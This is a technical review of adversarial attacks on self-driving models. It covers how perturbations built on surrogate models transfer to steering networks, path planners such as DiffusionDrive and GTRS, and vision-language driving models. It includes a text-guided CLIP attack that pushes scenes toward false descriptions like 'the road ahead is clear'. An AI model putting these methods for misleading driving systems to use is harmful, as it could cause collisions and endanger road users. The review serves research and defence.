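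They also measured how far an image is from the decision boundary, where a classifier's answer changes. This distance averaged 1.64 units in the direction of the attack, and the boundaries of two networks lay only 0.32 units apart. Their attack's 5-unit perturbation easily crosses both. This also explains why an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation is a poor choice when the attacker can't query the target model. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) tested two such attacks, and the perturbations hardly transferred.

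Perturbations do not always transfer between two models that are both easy to fool. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by adding an artificial pattern to digit images. A linear model and a quadratic model both learned the task well and were both easy to fool, but perturbations made for one did not fool the other, probably because the models relied on different features.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, prevented transfer on purpose. Their loss adds the errors of the models under attack and subtracts those of the models to be spared. Ordinary perturbations built on the classifier ResNet-50 also fooled VGG-16 on 50.28% of images. With the new loss, this fell to 0.58%, while success on ResNet-50 stayed above 99%. They had full access to both networks. They give the example of a carmaker that wants to disrupt a competitor's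 vehicles without affecting its own.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later limited the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They took non-robust features from classifiers trained on labelled images and tried to use them in other kinds of training, such as matching two views of the same picture or filling in hidden parts. In the worst case, a model trained on these features alone reached 31% of its normal accuracy on small images, compared with a worst case of 79% with robust features. Perturbations likewise transferred well between different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between identical architectures trained by different methods.

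The surrogate's training method may therefore matter more to an attacker than its architecture. A steering network that imitates human drivers learns from labelled examples, while CLIP learns by matching pictures with captions. On this evidence, a perturbation built on CLIP should transfer better to a vision-language driving model with a similar encoder than to a steering network, although Li and colleagues tested neither. Lu and colleagues' success across tasks is consistent with this view, because object detectors usually start from a classifier trained on labelled images.

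### Why robust surrogates transfer better

Adversarial training is a common defence in which the developer trains a model on perturbed images, choosing the weights θ that minimise the worst loss within the budget:

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(x + δ)]

Adversarial training makes a model harder to attack directly, but also makes it a better surrogate. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 image classifiers and compared some of them with ordinarily trained versions. Each percentage below is the victims' average accuracy under attack with a budget of 16/255, so a lower number means better transfer.

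| Surrogate | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat even without an attack (94.1% against 86.5% for two networks in the study by Springer and colleagues), so results are only safe to compare within a column, where the victims are the same. Within each column, attacks made with adversarially trained surrogates did more damage, and the gap was much larger when the victims were also adversarially trained.

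Springer and colleagues explain this by arguing that many non-robust features are small parts of things people can see, such as a dog's nose, rather than unrelated quirks of the data. A robust surrogate ignores faint patterns, so the attacker has to alter the larger ones, which ordinary networks also depend on. As evidence, they trained a network on non-robust features alone and tested it on images made to contain only robust ones. It scored between 21% and 24%, but if the two kinds of feature were unrelated, it should have done no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

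If the result holds for driving models, a carmaker that published a hardened vision model could be giving attackers a better surrogate for attacking other cars.

### Whether different models make the same mistake

Success rates for untargeted attacks count every wrong answer, so they do not show whether two models make the same mistake. Waseda and colleagues took images that both the source and victim models classified correctly, applied perturbations that fooled the source, and recorded whether the victim gave the correct answer, the source's wrong answer or a different wrong answer.

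Most of the victim's errors were the same as the source's. The more often a perturbation fooled the victim at all, the more often it produced the same mistake, with a correlation above 0.99. However, with one targeted attack, the victim made a different mistake from the source in about 20% of cases, even though the two networks had the same architecture and starting weights. A larger budget produced more matching mistakes but did not reduce the different ones.

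Waseda and colleagues explain this with non-robust features. A perturbed picture of a cat may contain faint features of both a dog and a frog, and the two models may weigh these differently. They showed that an attacker with access to both models can exploit this. On two of their datasets, more than 90% of such perturbations made each model give the wrong answer the attacker had chosen for it.

Adding a second surrogate made the victim's errors match the source's more often. In a targeted test on 5,000 images, the victim made the same mistake as the source 426 times and a different one 250 times. With the second surrogate, the counts were 842 and 216. However, the attack became weaker on the original source, where 1,988 of the perturbations failed to fool the model, up from 414.

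Two steering models make the equivalent of the same classification mistake when they err to the same side. Random steering errors do this half the time, whereas two random errors among nine wrong labels match only 11% of the time. If a perturbation pushes two driving models the same way in 60% of frames, that is therefore only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

### Left and right as equal answers

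Let f(x) be the steering output, with positive values to the right. A small perturbation changes it by about

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x)·δ

The largest shift to the right comes from δ = ε·sign(∇f(x)) and equals ε·‖∇f(x)‖₁, the budget times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Reversing every pixel change gives an equally large shift to the left. Both perturbations therefore work equally well for an untargeted attack that measures only the size of the error.

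Small details of the method determine which way the errors lean. If the loss is (f(x + δ) − f(x))², its gradient is zero when δ = 0, so the attacker has to start from a small random perturbation. The gradient steps then enlarge whatever shift that perturbation caused.

If the loss compares the output with the true angle y, as in the objective of Chernikova and colleagues, the surrogate's own error f(x) − y determines whether the attack pushes left or right. The first step pushes the steering further in the direction of that error. Suppose the surrogate steers 0.5° too far right and the perturbation can add 5° on either side. Pushing right gives an error of 5.5° and a squared loss of 30.25, while pushing left gives 4.5° and 20.25. A perturbation that always pushes right may therefore reflect only a slight rightward bias in the surrogate.

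Larger perturbations also break the symmetry because networks are only roughly linear. The second-order term, ½·δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, is the same for δ and −δ, so it strengthens the shift on one side and weakens it on the other.

A feature-based loss does not distinguish left from right, so the direction of the steering error depends on how the victim turns features into steering. Gupta and colleagues worked out an extreme case in which one network's features are a random rotation of another's, and the attacker adds the best perturbation for the first network directly to the features of the second. The effect on the second network is the effect on the first multiplied by cos θ, where θ is a random angle. This factor is equally likely to be positive or negative, and with 512 features its size is typically only about 3.5%. A pixel perturbation would affect these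 two networks identically, so the direction need not be random in practice. Two real driving models share some features and weigh them differently, so they presumably fall between these two cases.

Dispersion reduction might produce a more regular pattern of errors. In the simplified network y = w·a, suppose the attack makes every feature equal to the average ā. The output becomes ā·Σwᵢ, which no longer depends on where anything is in the picture. A steering network would then output much the same angle on every road. If that angle were close to straight ahead, the car would run wide on bends, to the right on left bends and to the left on right bends. Lu and colleagues did not test steering, so this is a prediction.

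### One pattern over many frames

A fixed perturbation δ shifts the steering in frame t by about ∇f(x_t)·δ. The average shift over a drive is therefore about ḡ·δ, where ḡ is the average gradient over its frames. The steering develops a steady bias only if the gradients tend to point the same way along δ. If the gradients are unrelated, the average of 400 of them is about one-twentieth as long as a single gradient, so no fixed perturbation can produce much bias.

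The choice of loss also affects whether the errors lean one way. A squared error summed over frames gives the same score to a pattern that always pushes hard right and one that pushes hard right in half of the frames and hard left in the rest. An attacker who wants a lasting drift to either side can instead maximise the absolute value of the average shift, and the attack is still untargeted because the attacker doesn't specify a direction.

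The best evidence that one pattern can work on many images comes from classifiers. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) start with an empty pattern and go through a set of images. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, they add the smallest extra change that does so, then shrink the total to fit the budget. They repeat this until the pattern works on enough images. With a budget of 10 brightness levels, the result changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new images, depending on the network. A pattern built on VGG-19 also transferred to five other networks, changing between 53.6% and 73.5% of their labels, depending on the network.

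To explain this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest route from each image to the decision boundary and found that these routes had much in common. A random perturbation changed 10% of labels, while one drawn at random from the 100 most common directions changed nearly 38%. Gradients play the same role for a steering model as these routes do for a classifier, so driving frames may well share directions too.

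This finding does not show whether the signs agree, because singular value decomposition, the method used to find the common directions, gives the same result if any of the routes is reversed. Steering gradients could all lie along one line, with half pointing left and half right. A fixed pattern along that line would then disturb every frame but cause no average drift.

Another result from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues does suggest that the errors can lean one way. For each class of image, they recorded the wrong label that the pattern caused most often. With GoogLeNet, a widely used classifier, many different classes shared the same few wrong labels, which they call dominant labels. The method does not target any particular label. They suspect that the dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so a push in almost any direction is likely to end in one of those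 regions.

A planner that scores a fixed set of candidate paths resembles a classifier. A universal perturbation might push it toward one dominant path, perhaps a hard stop or a gentle curve to one side, just as it can push a classifier toward a dominant label. The comparison is weaker for a network that outputs a single steering value, because it has no decision regions.

### Frames, runs and models

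The claim that an attack "pushes cars to the left" can mean several things, and each needs its own test.

| Consistency across | What changes in the test | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | Only the image | The pattern can make this model drift |
| Runs | The random start or the order of the training images | The method has a lean, beyond one lucky pattern |
| Models | Only the victim | An attacker could predict the direction for an unknown car |

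Separate runs of the same attack can produce very different patterns. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the images and built five patterns for the same network, any two had a normalised inner product of at most 0.1, where identical patterns would have 1. Patterns that differ this much could push a steering network in different directions, even if each one pushes the same way from frame to frame.

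Testing one pattern on a thousand frames therefore gives only one observation of which way the method pushes. Five independently built patterns would all push the same way by luck 1 time in 16, and ten would do so 1 time in 512. The images used to build the patterns, like the test routes, need a balance of left and right bends, and the surrogate's errors should not lean to one side.

For an attacker without queries, the hardest requirement is that the surrogate and victim models make the same error, because the attacker never learns which way the victim turned. Waseda and colleagues give some reason to expect this between similar models, and using several different surrogates should help. But even two copies of the same classifier with different training histories sometimes made different mistakes. How well perturbations transfer between driving models has to be tested on those models.

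### From a steering error to a drift

In this example of a steady lean, a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a straight road and its camera takes 20 frames a second, so the car moves one metre per frame. The perturbation causes a curvature error κ of 0.001 per metre, so the car follows a circle with a radius of one kilometre. In a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, this corresponds to turning the front wheels by only about 0.16°. Neither the driver nor the controller corrects the error.

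If the error is constant, the car accelerates sideways at v²κ = 0.4 m/s². After two seconds it has moved

y = ½ · v²κ · t² = ½ · 0.4 · 2² = 0.8 m

A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, has 0.85 metres on each side, so its wheels are almost on the line.

Now suppose that the errors have the same typical size but are independent from frame to frame and average zero. Each error turns the car by about 0.001 radians, and that small turn carries it sideways for the rest of the two seconds. An early error therefore counts for more than a late one. Because the signs are random, the squares of the 40 contributions add up, and the typical offset is

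0.001 · √(0.5² + 1.5² + … + 39.5²) ≈ 0.15 m

The gap widens with time. After four seconds, the constant error has moved the car 3.2 metres, while the random errors have typically moved it about 0.4 metres.

Real errors probably fall between these cases, since a fixed pattern should affect similar neighbouring frames in similar ways. If the error keeps its sign for a full second and then takes a new one at random, the typical offset after two seconds is about 0.63 metres. A perturbation can therefore be dangerous without consistently pushing the car left or right, as long as the error doesn't change direction too often.

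Feedback reduces the offset in both cases. Suppose that the system steers back towards the centre with a curvature of k·y when it is y metres off, and also corrects its heading. With a constant error κ, the car no longer drifts indefinitely but settles where the correction cancels the error:

y = κ / k

For k = 0.005 per square metre, the constant offset is 0.2 metres. With the same correction and enough damping to prevent swerving back and forth, the independent errors typically leave an offset of about 3 cm. A controller that also adds up past deviations can remove the constant offset if it can reliably measure the lane's centre. An attentive driver who takes over after one second finds the car 0.2 metres off its line and still moving sideways at 0.4 m/s.

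Whether the car can correct the drift depends on the source of its feedback. A path-following controller compares the car's position with the planned path, so it will accurately follow a path that the perturbation has bent. Detecting the drift requires a map, another sensor or the driving model itself, though the model has to work from the perturbed image. If the perturbation also halves the model's response to being off centre, k falls to 0.0025 and the steady offset doubles to 0.4 metres.

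The car's movement also changes the next image, and with it the model's gradient. A rightward push from the fixed pattern may weaken or reverse once the lane markings have moved left in the image, or it may grow as the car reaches positions that were rare in the model's training data.

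## Tests on recorded images: steering networks and path planners

Recorded images are the simplest way to test whether a perturbation built on one driving model disturbs another, because every model can receive the same frames. Researchers first tested networks that output a steering value, and later planners that choose among thousands of paths. The attacker had the victim model's weights in most of these tests, and the effects were usually much smaller in the few where it did not.

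### Steering networks

In 2019, Chernikova and colleagues attacked two steering networks with full access to both. For one image in ten, the squared steering error under attack was more than 20 times the error on the original image. This ratio is a poor measure of danger because the original error may be tiny. In one of their examples, the attack changed the predicted angle by only two degrees, from −4.25° to −2.25°.

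In *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (2020), Deng, Zheng and colleagues attacked the same two designs, Epoch and NVIDIA's DAVE-2, and the image classifier VGG16, which they adapted for steering. They trained all three on 33,805 real-road frames from a public dataset. The models output a steering value from −1 to 1, and an attack succeeded if it shifted that value by more than 0.3.

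In the black-box tests, the attacker built a perturbation on one network (the surrogate) and used it unchanged on the other two (the victims), without querying them. The surrogate and victims were trained on the same frames, an advantage few real attackers would have. Deng and colleagues tested only three of their five attacks this way, because the other two need information from the victim for every new frame. The averages below cover three networks for the white-box attacks and six surrogate-victim pairs for the black-box attacks. A generator is a neural network that learns to produce perturbations.

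| Attack | White-box success | Black-box success | Best black-box pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-sign steps, per image | 35.7% | Not tried | |
| Optimisation, per image | 95.4% | Not tried | |
| Optimisation, universal | 99.9% | 8.7% | 30.0% |
| Generator, per image | 99.2% | 0.65% | 2.5% |
| Generator, universal | 97.5% | 3.7% | 8.4% |

Using one fixed pattern for all images barely reduced the attack's success, but transferring that pattern to another network nearly eliminated it. More than half of the 8.7% comes from one pair, VGG16 to DAVE-2. The rate from DAVE-2 to VGG16 was 2.6%. Deng and colleagues concluded that perturbations from the more complex network transfer better, but on Epoch the universal pattern from VGG16 (3.9%) did worse than the one from DAVE-2 (9.8%).

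Part of the drop may come from how the study counts success. The attacks aim for a shift of 0.3 in one fixed direction, and 0.3 is also the threshold for success. An attack that succeeds on the surrogate can therefore fail on a victim that responds slightly less strongly. On one example frame, the universal optimisation attack reached 0.72, the universal generator 0.51 and the per-image generator 0.41. The three attacks transferred in the same order, as they would if the victims responded similarly but more weakly. One frame is weak evidence for this explanation, but the threshold is certainly high compared with the steering in the dataset. A network that always steered straight ahead would have a root-mean-square error of 0.207 on the test frames, so most of the steering is smaller than 0.3. The study would not have counted a steady shift of 0.1 as an effect.

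Deng and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they did not test. They suggest that steering networks fit the data with different "hyper-planes", whereas classifiers trained for the same task learn similar decision boundaries. The two kinds of test also differ in strictness, since a classifier's label changes as soon as an image crosses the boundary. Another observation by Deng and colleagues fits their explanation better. When they amplified the generators' patterns, the patterns resembled the yellow and white lane lines in the picture, which all three networks presumably use. The patterns still transferred badly, so the networks may respond to the same lines in different ways.

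Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Driving*, measured the size of the shift, again on a scale from −1 to 1. Over 800 attacks of equal strength, perturbations made for a single image moved the steering by 0.478 on average, and a universal one moved it by 0.111. Random noise moved it by only 0.002, so the network was not reacting to just any disturbance. Both attacks were white-box and targeted, with the attacker choosing the direction of the shift, so the figures don't show which way an untargeted attack would push the steering. The average shift of 0.111 is about 55 times the effect of noise but well below the threshold that Deng and colleagues used.

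### One pattern for steering and speed

Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, built a single pattern that changes steering and acceleration together. (The work first appeared in a journal in 2024.) Their attacker has the victim's weights and wants the car to steer right and speed up. For each frame and each control, the attacker minimises

L = (1/β) · exp(−d · (f(x + δ) − f(x)) / β)

where d is +1 or −1 for the chosen direction and β sets how sharply the loss changes. The exponential heavily penalises a shift to the wrong side and gives little extra credit for a very large shift to the right side. With β = 2, two frames that each shift by +2 have a total loss of 0.37, while shifts of +5 and −1 give 0.87, although the average shift is the same. A squared error with no chosen direction would favour the second pair.

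The method also adjusts the weights of the two controls as it runs, so that neither dominates the pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 14 videos of 15 to 66 frames, with a limit of 2 brightness levels for simulated images and 5 for real ones. On the simulated videos, the pattern shifted the outputs of one network, CILRS, by signed averages of 29.2° to the right and 22.3 km/h in speed. For a related network, CILR, the signed averages were 25.6° and 19.6 km/h.

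The work on universal perturbations for classifiers left open whether one pattern can push a steering network the same way on many frames. On CILRS, the patterns almost always did, shifting the steering more than 3.5° to the right on 96.3% of frames and more than 28° on 45.4%. However, Zhang and colleagues tested each pattern on the same frames they used to build it. "Universal" here means one pattern for one short video and one known model.

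The effect was much smaller on real videos. The predictions of MotionTransformer, the network tested, shifted by 3.54° and 11.0 km/h on average, and the shift exceeded 3.5° in only a third of frames. MotionTransformer also receives optical flow, which describes how points in the image move between frames, and Zhang and colleagues did not alter that input. In a real car, the disturbed frames would presumably affect the optical flow too.

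In the same videos, attacks often pushed the model in the wrong direction. The attacker wanted MotionTransformer to steer right, but DeepBillboard, an older method, pushed it left on average in three of the seven videos. DeepBillboard updates its pattern according to the size of the steering error and ignores the sign. DeepManeuver does aim for a side, but it pushed the model left in four videos. If an attacker with the victim's weights gets the direction wrong this often, one without them has little reason to expect a push to a particular side.

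An attack that can make a new pattern for every frame could always reuse the universal one, so at its best it is at least as strong on the same objective. Yet the strongest per-frame attack in the comparison shifted CILRS by only 16.6° on average. The universal pattern's larger effect must therefore come from differences in the objective or in how well each method searched, rather than from an inherent advantage of fixed patterns.

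### How a small score change replaces a path

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, June 2026) examines four planners that score a fixed list of candidate paths. DiffusionDrive starts from 20 typical paths and refines them in two steps. The other three are versions of the GTRS planner, with lists of 4,096 paths (GTRS-DP), 8,192 (GTRS-Aug) and 16,384 (GTRS-Dense).

All four work in the same way:

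1. An encoder turns the camera images into a map of features, Z, as if seen from above.
2. The planner takes its fixed list of candidate paths.
3. One or more small networks, the scoring heads, use Z to give each path v a score ℓᵥ.
4. The planner selects the path with the highest score.
5. No separate geometric check compares that path with the road or other vehicles.

Suppose a safe path scores 8.02 and an unsafe one 8.00. A perturbation that lowers the first score by 0.015 and raises the second by 0.015 reverses their order, so the car receives the whole unsafe path. The choice would stay the same if each score changed by only 0.009, or if both rose by the same amount, however large.

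The selection step gives the attacker no useful gradient, because the chosen path stays the same until it suddenly changes. Bouzidi and colleagues therefore replace it, while building the perturbation, with a weighted average of all the paths:

τ̂ = Σᵥ softmax(β·ℓᵥ) · τᵥ

Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Paths with high scores get large weights, so the gradient shows which pixel changes would give the highest score to a path that is currently just below the top.

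They also derive a condition for a switch. Let m be the gap between the safe and unsafe scores, ΔZ the change in the features, and L the most that a score can change per unit of ΔZ. A switch then requires

2L · ‖ΔZ‖ > m

Bouzidi and colleagues call this condition sufficient, but they prove only that it is necessary, meaning that a smaller change cannot reverse the order. A larger change may still leave the order unchanged, for example by raising both scores together. The claim that these planners are fragile therefore depends on the experiments.

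The paper also argues that longer lists make a switch easier because they contain more unsafe paths with scores close to the best. The experiments give little support for this, since GTRS-Dense has the longest list but was the hardest to attack. GTRS-Dense also combines several safety scores, which may have protected it. A long list also contains many nearly identical safe paths, and switching between them would do no harm.

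### What an untargeted attack does to these planners

Bouzidi and colleagues ran the main tests on recorded drives from NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks a planned path against safety rules. They altered only the front camera's images, with a budget of 8/255, and computed a new perturbation for each scene in 20 steps. Every attacker in these tests had access to the planner's weights.

The untargeted attack raises the planner's training loss, so it also needs the correct answers, including the path the human driver later took, which no attacker could know in live traffic. A second attack disturbs only the encoder's features. The paper's own method, DERAIL, rewards three kinds of dangerous path: driving forward regardless of traffic, moving far to either side, and braking abruptly. It is more selective than an attack that accepts any error, though it does not choose between left and right. Each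 cell below gives the NAVSIM score, where 1 is best, and the share of scenes with an at-fault collision.

| Planner | No attack | Untargeted | Features only | DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.91 / 1.0% | 0.77 / 9.1% | 0.92 / 1.0% | 0.37 / 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 0.78 / 11.3% | 0.42 / 29.8% | 0.62 / 16.0% | 0.16 / 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 0.83 / 9.5% | 0.46 / 30.7% | 0.64 / 11.2% | 0.22 / 45.0% |
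| GTRS-Dense | 0.83 / 7.9% | 0.69 / 8.0% | 0.67 / 5.7% | 0.50 / 25.8% |

The untargeted attack seriously degraded two of the planners. On GTRS-Dense, it hardly changed the collision rate but raised the share of scenes in which the planned path left the drivable area from 1.0% to 10.7%. The attack on features had no effect on DiffusionDrive, even with the victim's own encoder. That is discouraging for a black-box attacker, who has at best a similar encoder and cannot access the scores.

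DERAIL was much stronger with the same budget, which suggests that a general loss uses much of the allowed perturbation on errors that do not change the chosen path. The objective also affects how the planner fails. In a smaller test on DiffusionDrive, removing the reward for sideways movement cut the share of paths that left the drivable area from 40.5% to 3.8%, while the collision rate fell only from 63.3% to 46.8%.

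The paper's headline success rate of 100% is less informative than these figures because any fall in the score counts as a success. By that standard, randomly textured patches succeeded in 42% to 55% of cases, although they changed the average scores by no more than 0.5%. The attack on DiffusionDrive's features succeeded by the same standard in 44% of cases, even though the average score rose slightly.

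Even a change of 2/255 raised GTRS-Aug's collision rate from 11.4% to 30.4%, compared with 50.6% at 8/255. Changes of 16/255 and 32/255 both raised it only slightly further, to 54.4%. Common image processing did not reliably remove the effect. Smoothing the images reduced DERAIL's damage to DiffusionDrive's score from 58% to 33%, but smoothing, added noise and colour changes all did little to help the GTRS planners.

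Bouzidi and colleagues also tested a single fixed pattern applied to every frame, which is what an attacker who cannot query the model would need. It reduced DiffusionDrive's score by 42%, compared with 58% when each frame had its own perturbation. The reductions for GTRS-Dense were 28% and 47%, and on GTRS-DP the fixed pattern did about as much damage as the separate perturbations. As in the tests by Deng and colleagues, the attack was still effective without a new perturbation for each frame.

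A simulated patch had less effect. In each recorded image, the researchers placed a patch on the nearest suitable vehicle, covering half the vehicle's height and width. The patches raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6%, while a random texture raised it to 2.2%. GTRS-DP's collision rate rose only from 9.3% to 10.7%. The attacker again had the model's weights and trained each patch on the same recorded drive used to test it.

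### Transfer between planners

For the black-box test, Bouzidi and colleagues built one fixed pattern on each planner and applied it to the other three, which gives 12 pairs. The paper reports near-zero transfer for the six pairs that combine DiffusionDrive with a version of GTRS. Transfer was larger between versions of GTRS, though the table gives only five of those six pairs.

| Built on | Tested on | NAVSIM score | Collision rate |
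|---|---|---|---|
| GTRS-DP | GTRS-Dense | 0.86 → 0.78 | 6.3% → 10.1% |
| GTRS-DP | GTRS-Aug | 0.84 → 0.80 | 11.4% → 15.2% |
| GTRS-Aug | GTRS-Dense | 0.86 → 0.84 | 6.3% → 7.6% |
| GTRS-Dense | GTRS-DP | 0.87 → 0.81 | 5.1% → 11.4% |
| GTRS-Dense | GTRS-Aug | 0.84 → 0.81 | 11.4% → 15.2% |

The same patterns cut the score to 0.09 for GTRS-DP, 0.49 for GTRS-Aug and 0.57 for GTRS-Dense when used on the planners they were built for. Most of the effect was therefore lost in transfer, even between closely related planners. The collision counts are also small. All the collision rates are multiples of 1/79, so the test probably covered 79 scenes, and the transferred patterns added between one and five collisions per pair. The scores fell in all five pairs, but without a test of equally strong noise it is hard to know how much of the fall the computed pattern caused.

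Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the partial transfer to the GTRS planners having the same type of encoder, the same cropping and resizing of images, and a common module that arranges the features as a view from above. They note that DiffusionDrive has a different encoder and receives images of 256 × 1024 pixels, while GTRS receives 512 × 2048, so resizing would alter the pattern differently.

The paper's details only partly support this plausible explanation. GTRS-Aug shares all the listed components with its relatives yet lost only about 0.03 points, so a shared encoder design is evidently not a sufficient explanation. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute this small loss to GTRS-Aug's training on altered images, which is reasonable but adds a second cause. The difference in image size is also uncertain, because another part of the appendix gives 256 × 1024 for both families.

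They also observe that patterns from GTRS-DP transferred better to GTRS-Dense than the reverse, and attribute this to GTRS-DP's 100 refinement steps. But to save memory, they used only five steps when building the perturbations. The difference is about 0.02 points, and it reverses when counting collisions, since GTRS-DP's patterns caused three more in GTRS-Dense, while GTRS-Dense's caused five more in GTRS-DP. The paper does not report retraining one planner with another's encoder or giving both families images of the same size, either of which would separate the possible causes.

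The near-zero transfer also comes from a basic attack. Each pattern was computed on a single surrogate, without random resizing. Random resizing and multiple surrogates have improved transfer between classifiers, and Bouzidi and colleagues recommend both for future attacks. Their result is also for faint pixel patterns, and visible patches have transferred much better in simulated drives.

### What a "gray-box" attacker knows

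*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, which Zeng, He and colleagues published in May 2026, reports better transfer in one direction. The researchers call their attacker "gray-box" and write in the abstract that it needs to know only that the victim contains a Transformer, a common type of neural network that relates each part of its input to the others. But the method also requires the gradients of the victim's own Transformer, though not those of the path-planning module. In the main tests, the attacker therefore has white-box access to the part of the victim that processes images.

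The attack changes the image through a generative model:

1. An encoder compresses the image into a short code, and a flow-matching model converts this into a noise-like code z. Such a model learns the direction, or velocity u, that leads from noise to a realistic image.
2. The attacker adds one perturbation to the code and another to the velocity, and takes a single step back: z_adv = (z + δ_z) − (u + δ_u).
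3. A decoder turns the result into an image.
4. The attacker measures how far the victim's features have moved, with extra weight on the road and on regions that the Transformer relies on, and adjusts both perturbations.

The attacker repeats the last three steps 50 times. The limits apply to the code and the velocity, so the attack has no fixed ε for each pixel. One image takes about 6.7 seconds on a powerful graphics card, far too long to process every frame from a moving car's camera.

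Zeng and colleagues tested two driving models, TransFuser, which uses camera and lidar, and SimLingo, a vision-language driving model. An attack succeeded if the planned path led to a collision, left the road or strayed too far from its lane. When the attack had access to the victim's Transformer, it succeeded 69% to 88% of the time on TransFuser and 86% to 87% on SimLingo. An ordinary many-step gradient attack reached 95% to 97% on SimLingo, but its changes were easier to see.

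The new method's perturbations built on SimLingo succeeded on TransFuser only 12.8% of the time, compared with 12.6% for an older attack that uses a different type of generative model. In the opposite direction, all six attacks in the comparison performed similarly. They succeeded between 45% and 51% of the time, with the new method at 46.7%, and moved the path by 1.2 to 1.3 metres.

The weakest of the six attacks, which changes an image's colours, makes this result especially doubtful. It succeeded on SimLingo in only 25% to 32% of cases when built on SimLingo itself, but in 45% when built on TransFuser. An attack should not succeed more often when it is built on a different model. Perhaps SimLingo reacts strongly to almost any change in the images used for this test. Zeng and colleagues report no results for random noise that could settle this.

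### When the car has to live with its errors

Tests on recorded images can measure how sensitive a model is, whether its errors keep the same sign and whether a pattern transfers, but not whether the car recovers. Zeng and colleagues also let SimLingo drive ten routes in CARLA while they disturbed one frame in ten. Without an attack, SimLingo completed every route. The table compares the results of six attacks on recorded daytime images with their results in the simulator.

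| Attack | Success on recorded images | Route completed in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Many-step gradient | 95.5% | 23.1% |
| Flow matching | 87.1% | 17.3% |
| Single-step gradient | 79.5% | 42.3% |
| Perceptual colour distance | 71.4% | 10.6% |
| Diffusion model | 60.0% | 5.1% |
| Recolouring | 32.3% | 0.0% |

The attacks rank in almost the opposite order in the simulator, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between success on recordings and loss of route completion. Recolouring looked weakest on recorded images, but in the simulator the car never started moving. A possible reason is that a recording moves on to the next scene even if the model's output would stop the car, whereas a stationary car in the simulator stays in the same scene. Ten routes are too few for a firm ranking, particularly in a simulator whose results vary from run to run.

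The attacks also caused different kinds of failure. Flow matching produced the highest off-road rate of the six attacks, 40.1%. With the recoloured images, the car never went off the road because it did not leave its starting point.

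## Tests on driving models that use language

Many vision-language driving models take their vision encoder from public research on matching pictures with text. An attacker who cannot query the car can use the public encoder as a surrogate that closely resembles part of the victim model. Because the encoder links pictures to text, the attacker can also describe the desired mistake in words. Wang and colleagues used both methods in Cascading Adversarial Disruption (CAD), which they published in January 2025 as a first step towards black-box attacks designed for such models.

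### How CAD builds a perturbation

CLIP has one encoder for images, φ, and one for text, ψ. Its training brings the features of a picture close to those of a matching caption, so the cosine of the angle between them measures how well a text describes a picture. For each scene, the attacker prepares a deceptive text t and uses a surrogate model to judge whether the scene is safe or unsafe. In simplified form, without the weights of the terms, the attacker then maximises

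cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(t)) + R(x + δ) − cos(φ(x + δ), φ(x))

where R grows as the surrogate's judgement of the scene reverses. Each pixel may change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose that a pedestrian is stepping onto a crossing and the deceptive text is "the road ahead is clear". The terms then do the following:

- The text loss moves the image's features towards those of the false description.
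- The safety loss turns the surrogate's reading from "unsafe" to "safe".
- The feature loss moves the image away from its own clean features, in any direction.

Driving models of this kind often reason in stages, first identifying what is in the scene, then predicting what will happen next and deciding what the car should do. Wang and colleagues use the deceptive text to disturb the early stages, because a false observation can cause errors in every later step. They use the safety loss to adapt the attack as the scene changes. For example, "The road ahead is clear" does no harm on an empty road, where detecting a danger that isn't there would be more damaging.

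The feature loss would probably be weak on its own. When Bouzidi and colleagues disturbed only the features of the planner DiffusionDrive, the planner's score did not fall, even though they had its own encoder. Most directions away from the clean features may not correspond to any particular description of the road. The text loss moves the features in a direction that has a meaning in CLIP, and a language model trained on CLIP's features may well interpret that direction the same way.

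An attack's success therefore depends heavily on how much the victim differs from the surrogate. According to Fernandez and colleagues, Dolphins, a driving model that answers questions about video, uses a standard version of CLIP as its encoder. For an attack built on CLIP, that encoder is at least closely related to the surrogate and may have the same weights. CAD sends no queries, but success on Dolphins is weak evidence that it would work on a car whose encoder has a different origin.

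### A chosen text but no required answer

CAD is a targeted attack if the definition refers to the loss, which pulls the image towards a text that the attacker has chosen, but not if it refers to the condition for success. Wang and colleagues count any answer that contradicts the scene or breaks the rules as a success. If the deceptive text describes a clear road and the model responds by advising a sharp turn into a barrier, the attack succeeds by their criterion, although a targeted attack would have failed because the model did not make the intended mistake.

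CAD's condition for success makes it an untargeted attack. It uses the text to find a harmful direction, much as the DERAIL attack on path planners rewarded a few kinds of dangerous path without requiring a particular one. But the text also adds information that a plain untargeted loss lacks, so if CAD does better than such a loss, part of the advantage may come from a sensible choice of mistake, which has to suit each scene.

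The text also gives the errors a direction in meaning, which need not correspond to left or right. A false claim that the road is clear should make the car keep going, and a false claim of danger should make it brake. The safety loss favours the first error in dangerous scenes and the second in safe ones, so the change in speed has opposite signs between the two.

Averages can hide this. Suppose that 95 of 100 scenes are safe and the attack lowers the planned speed by 4 km/h in each of them, while raising it by 10 km/h in the five dangerous ones. The signed average is

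(95 × (−4) + 5 × 10) / 100 = −3.3 km/h

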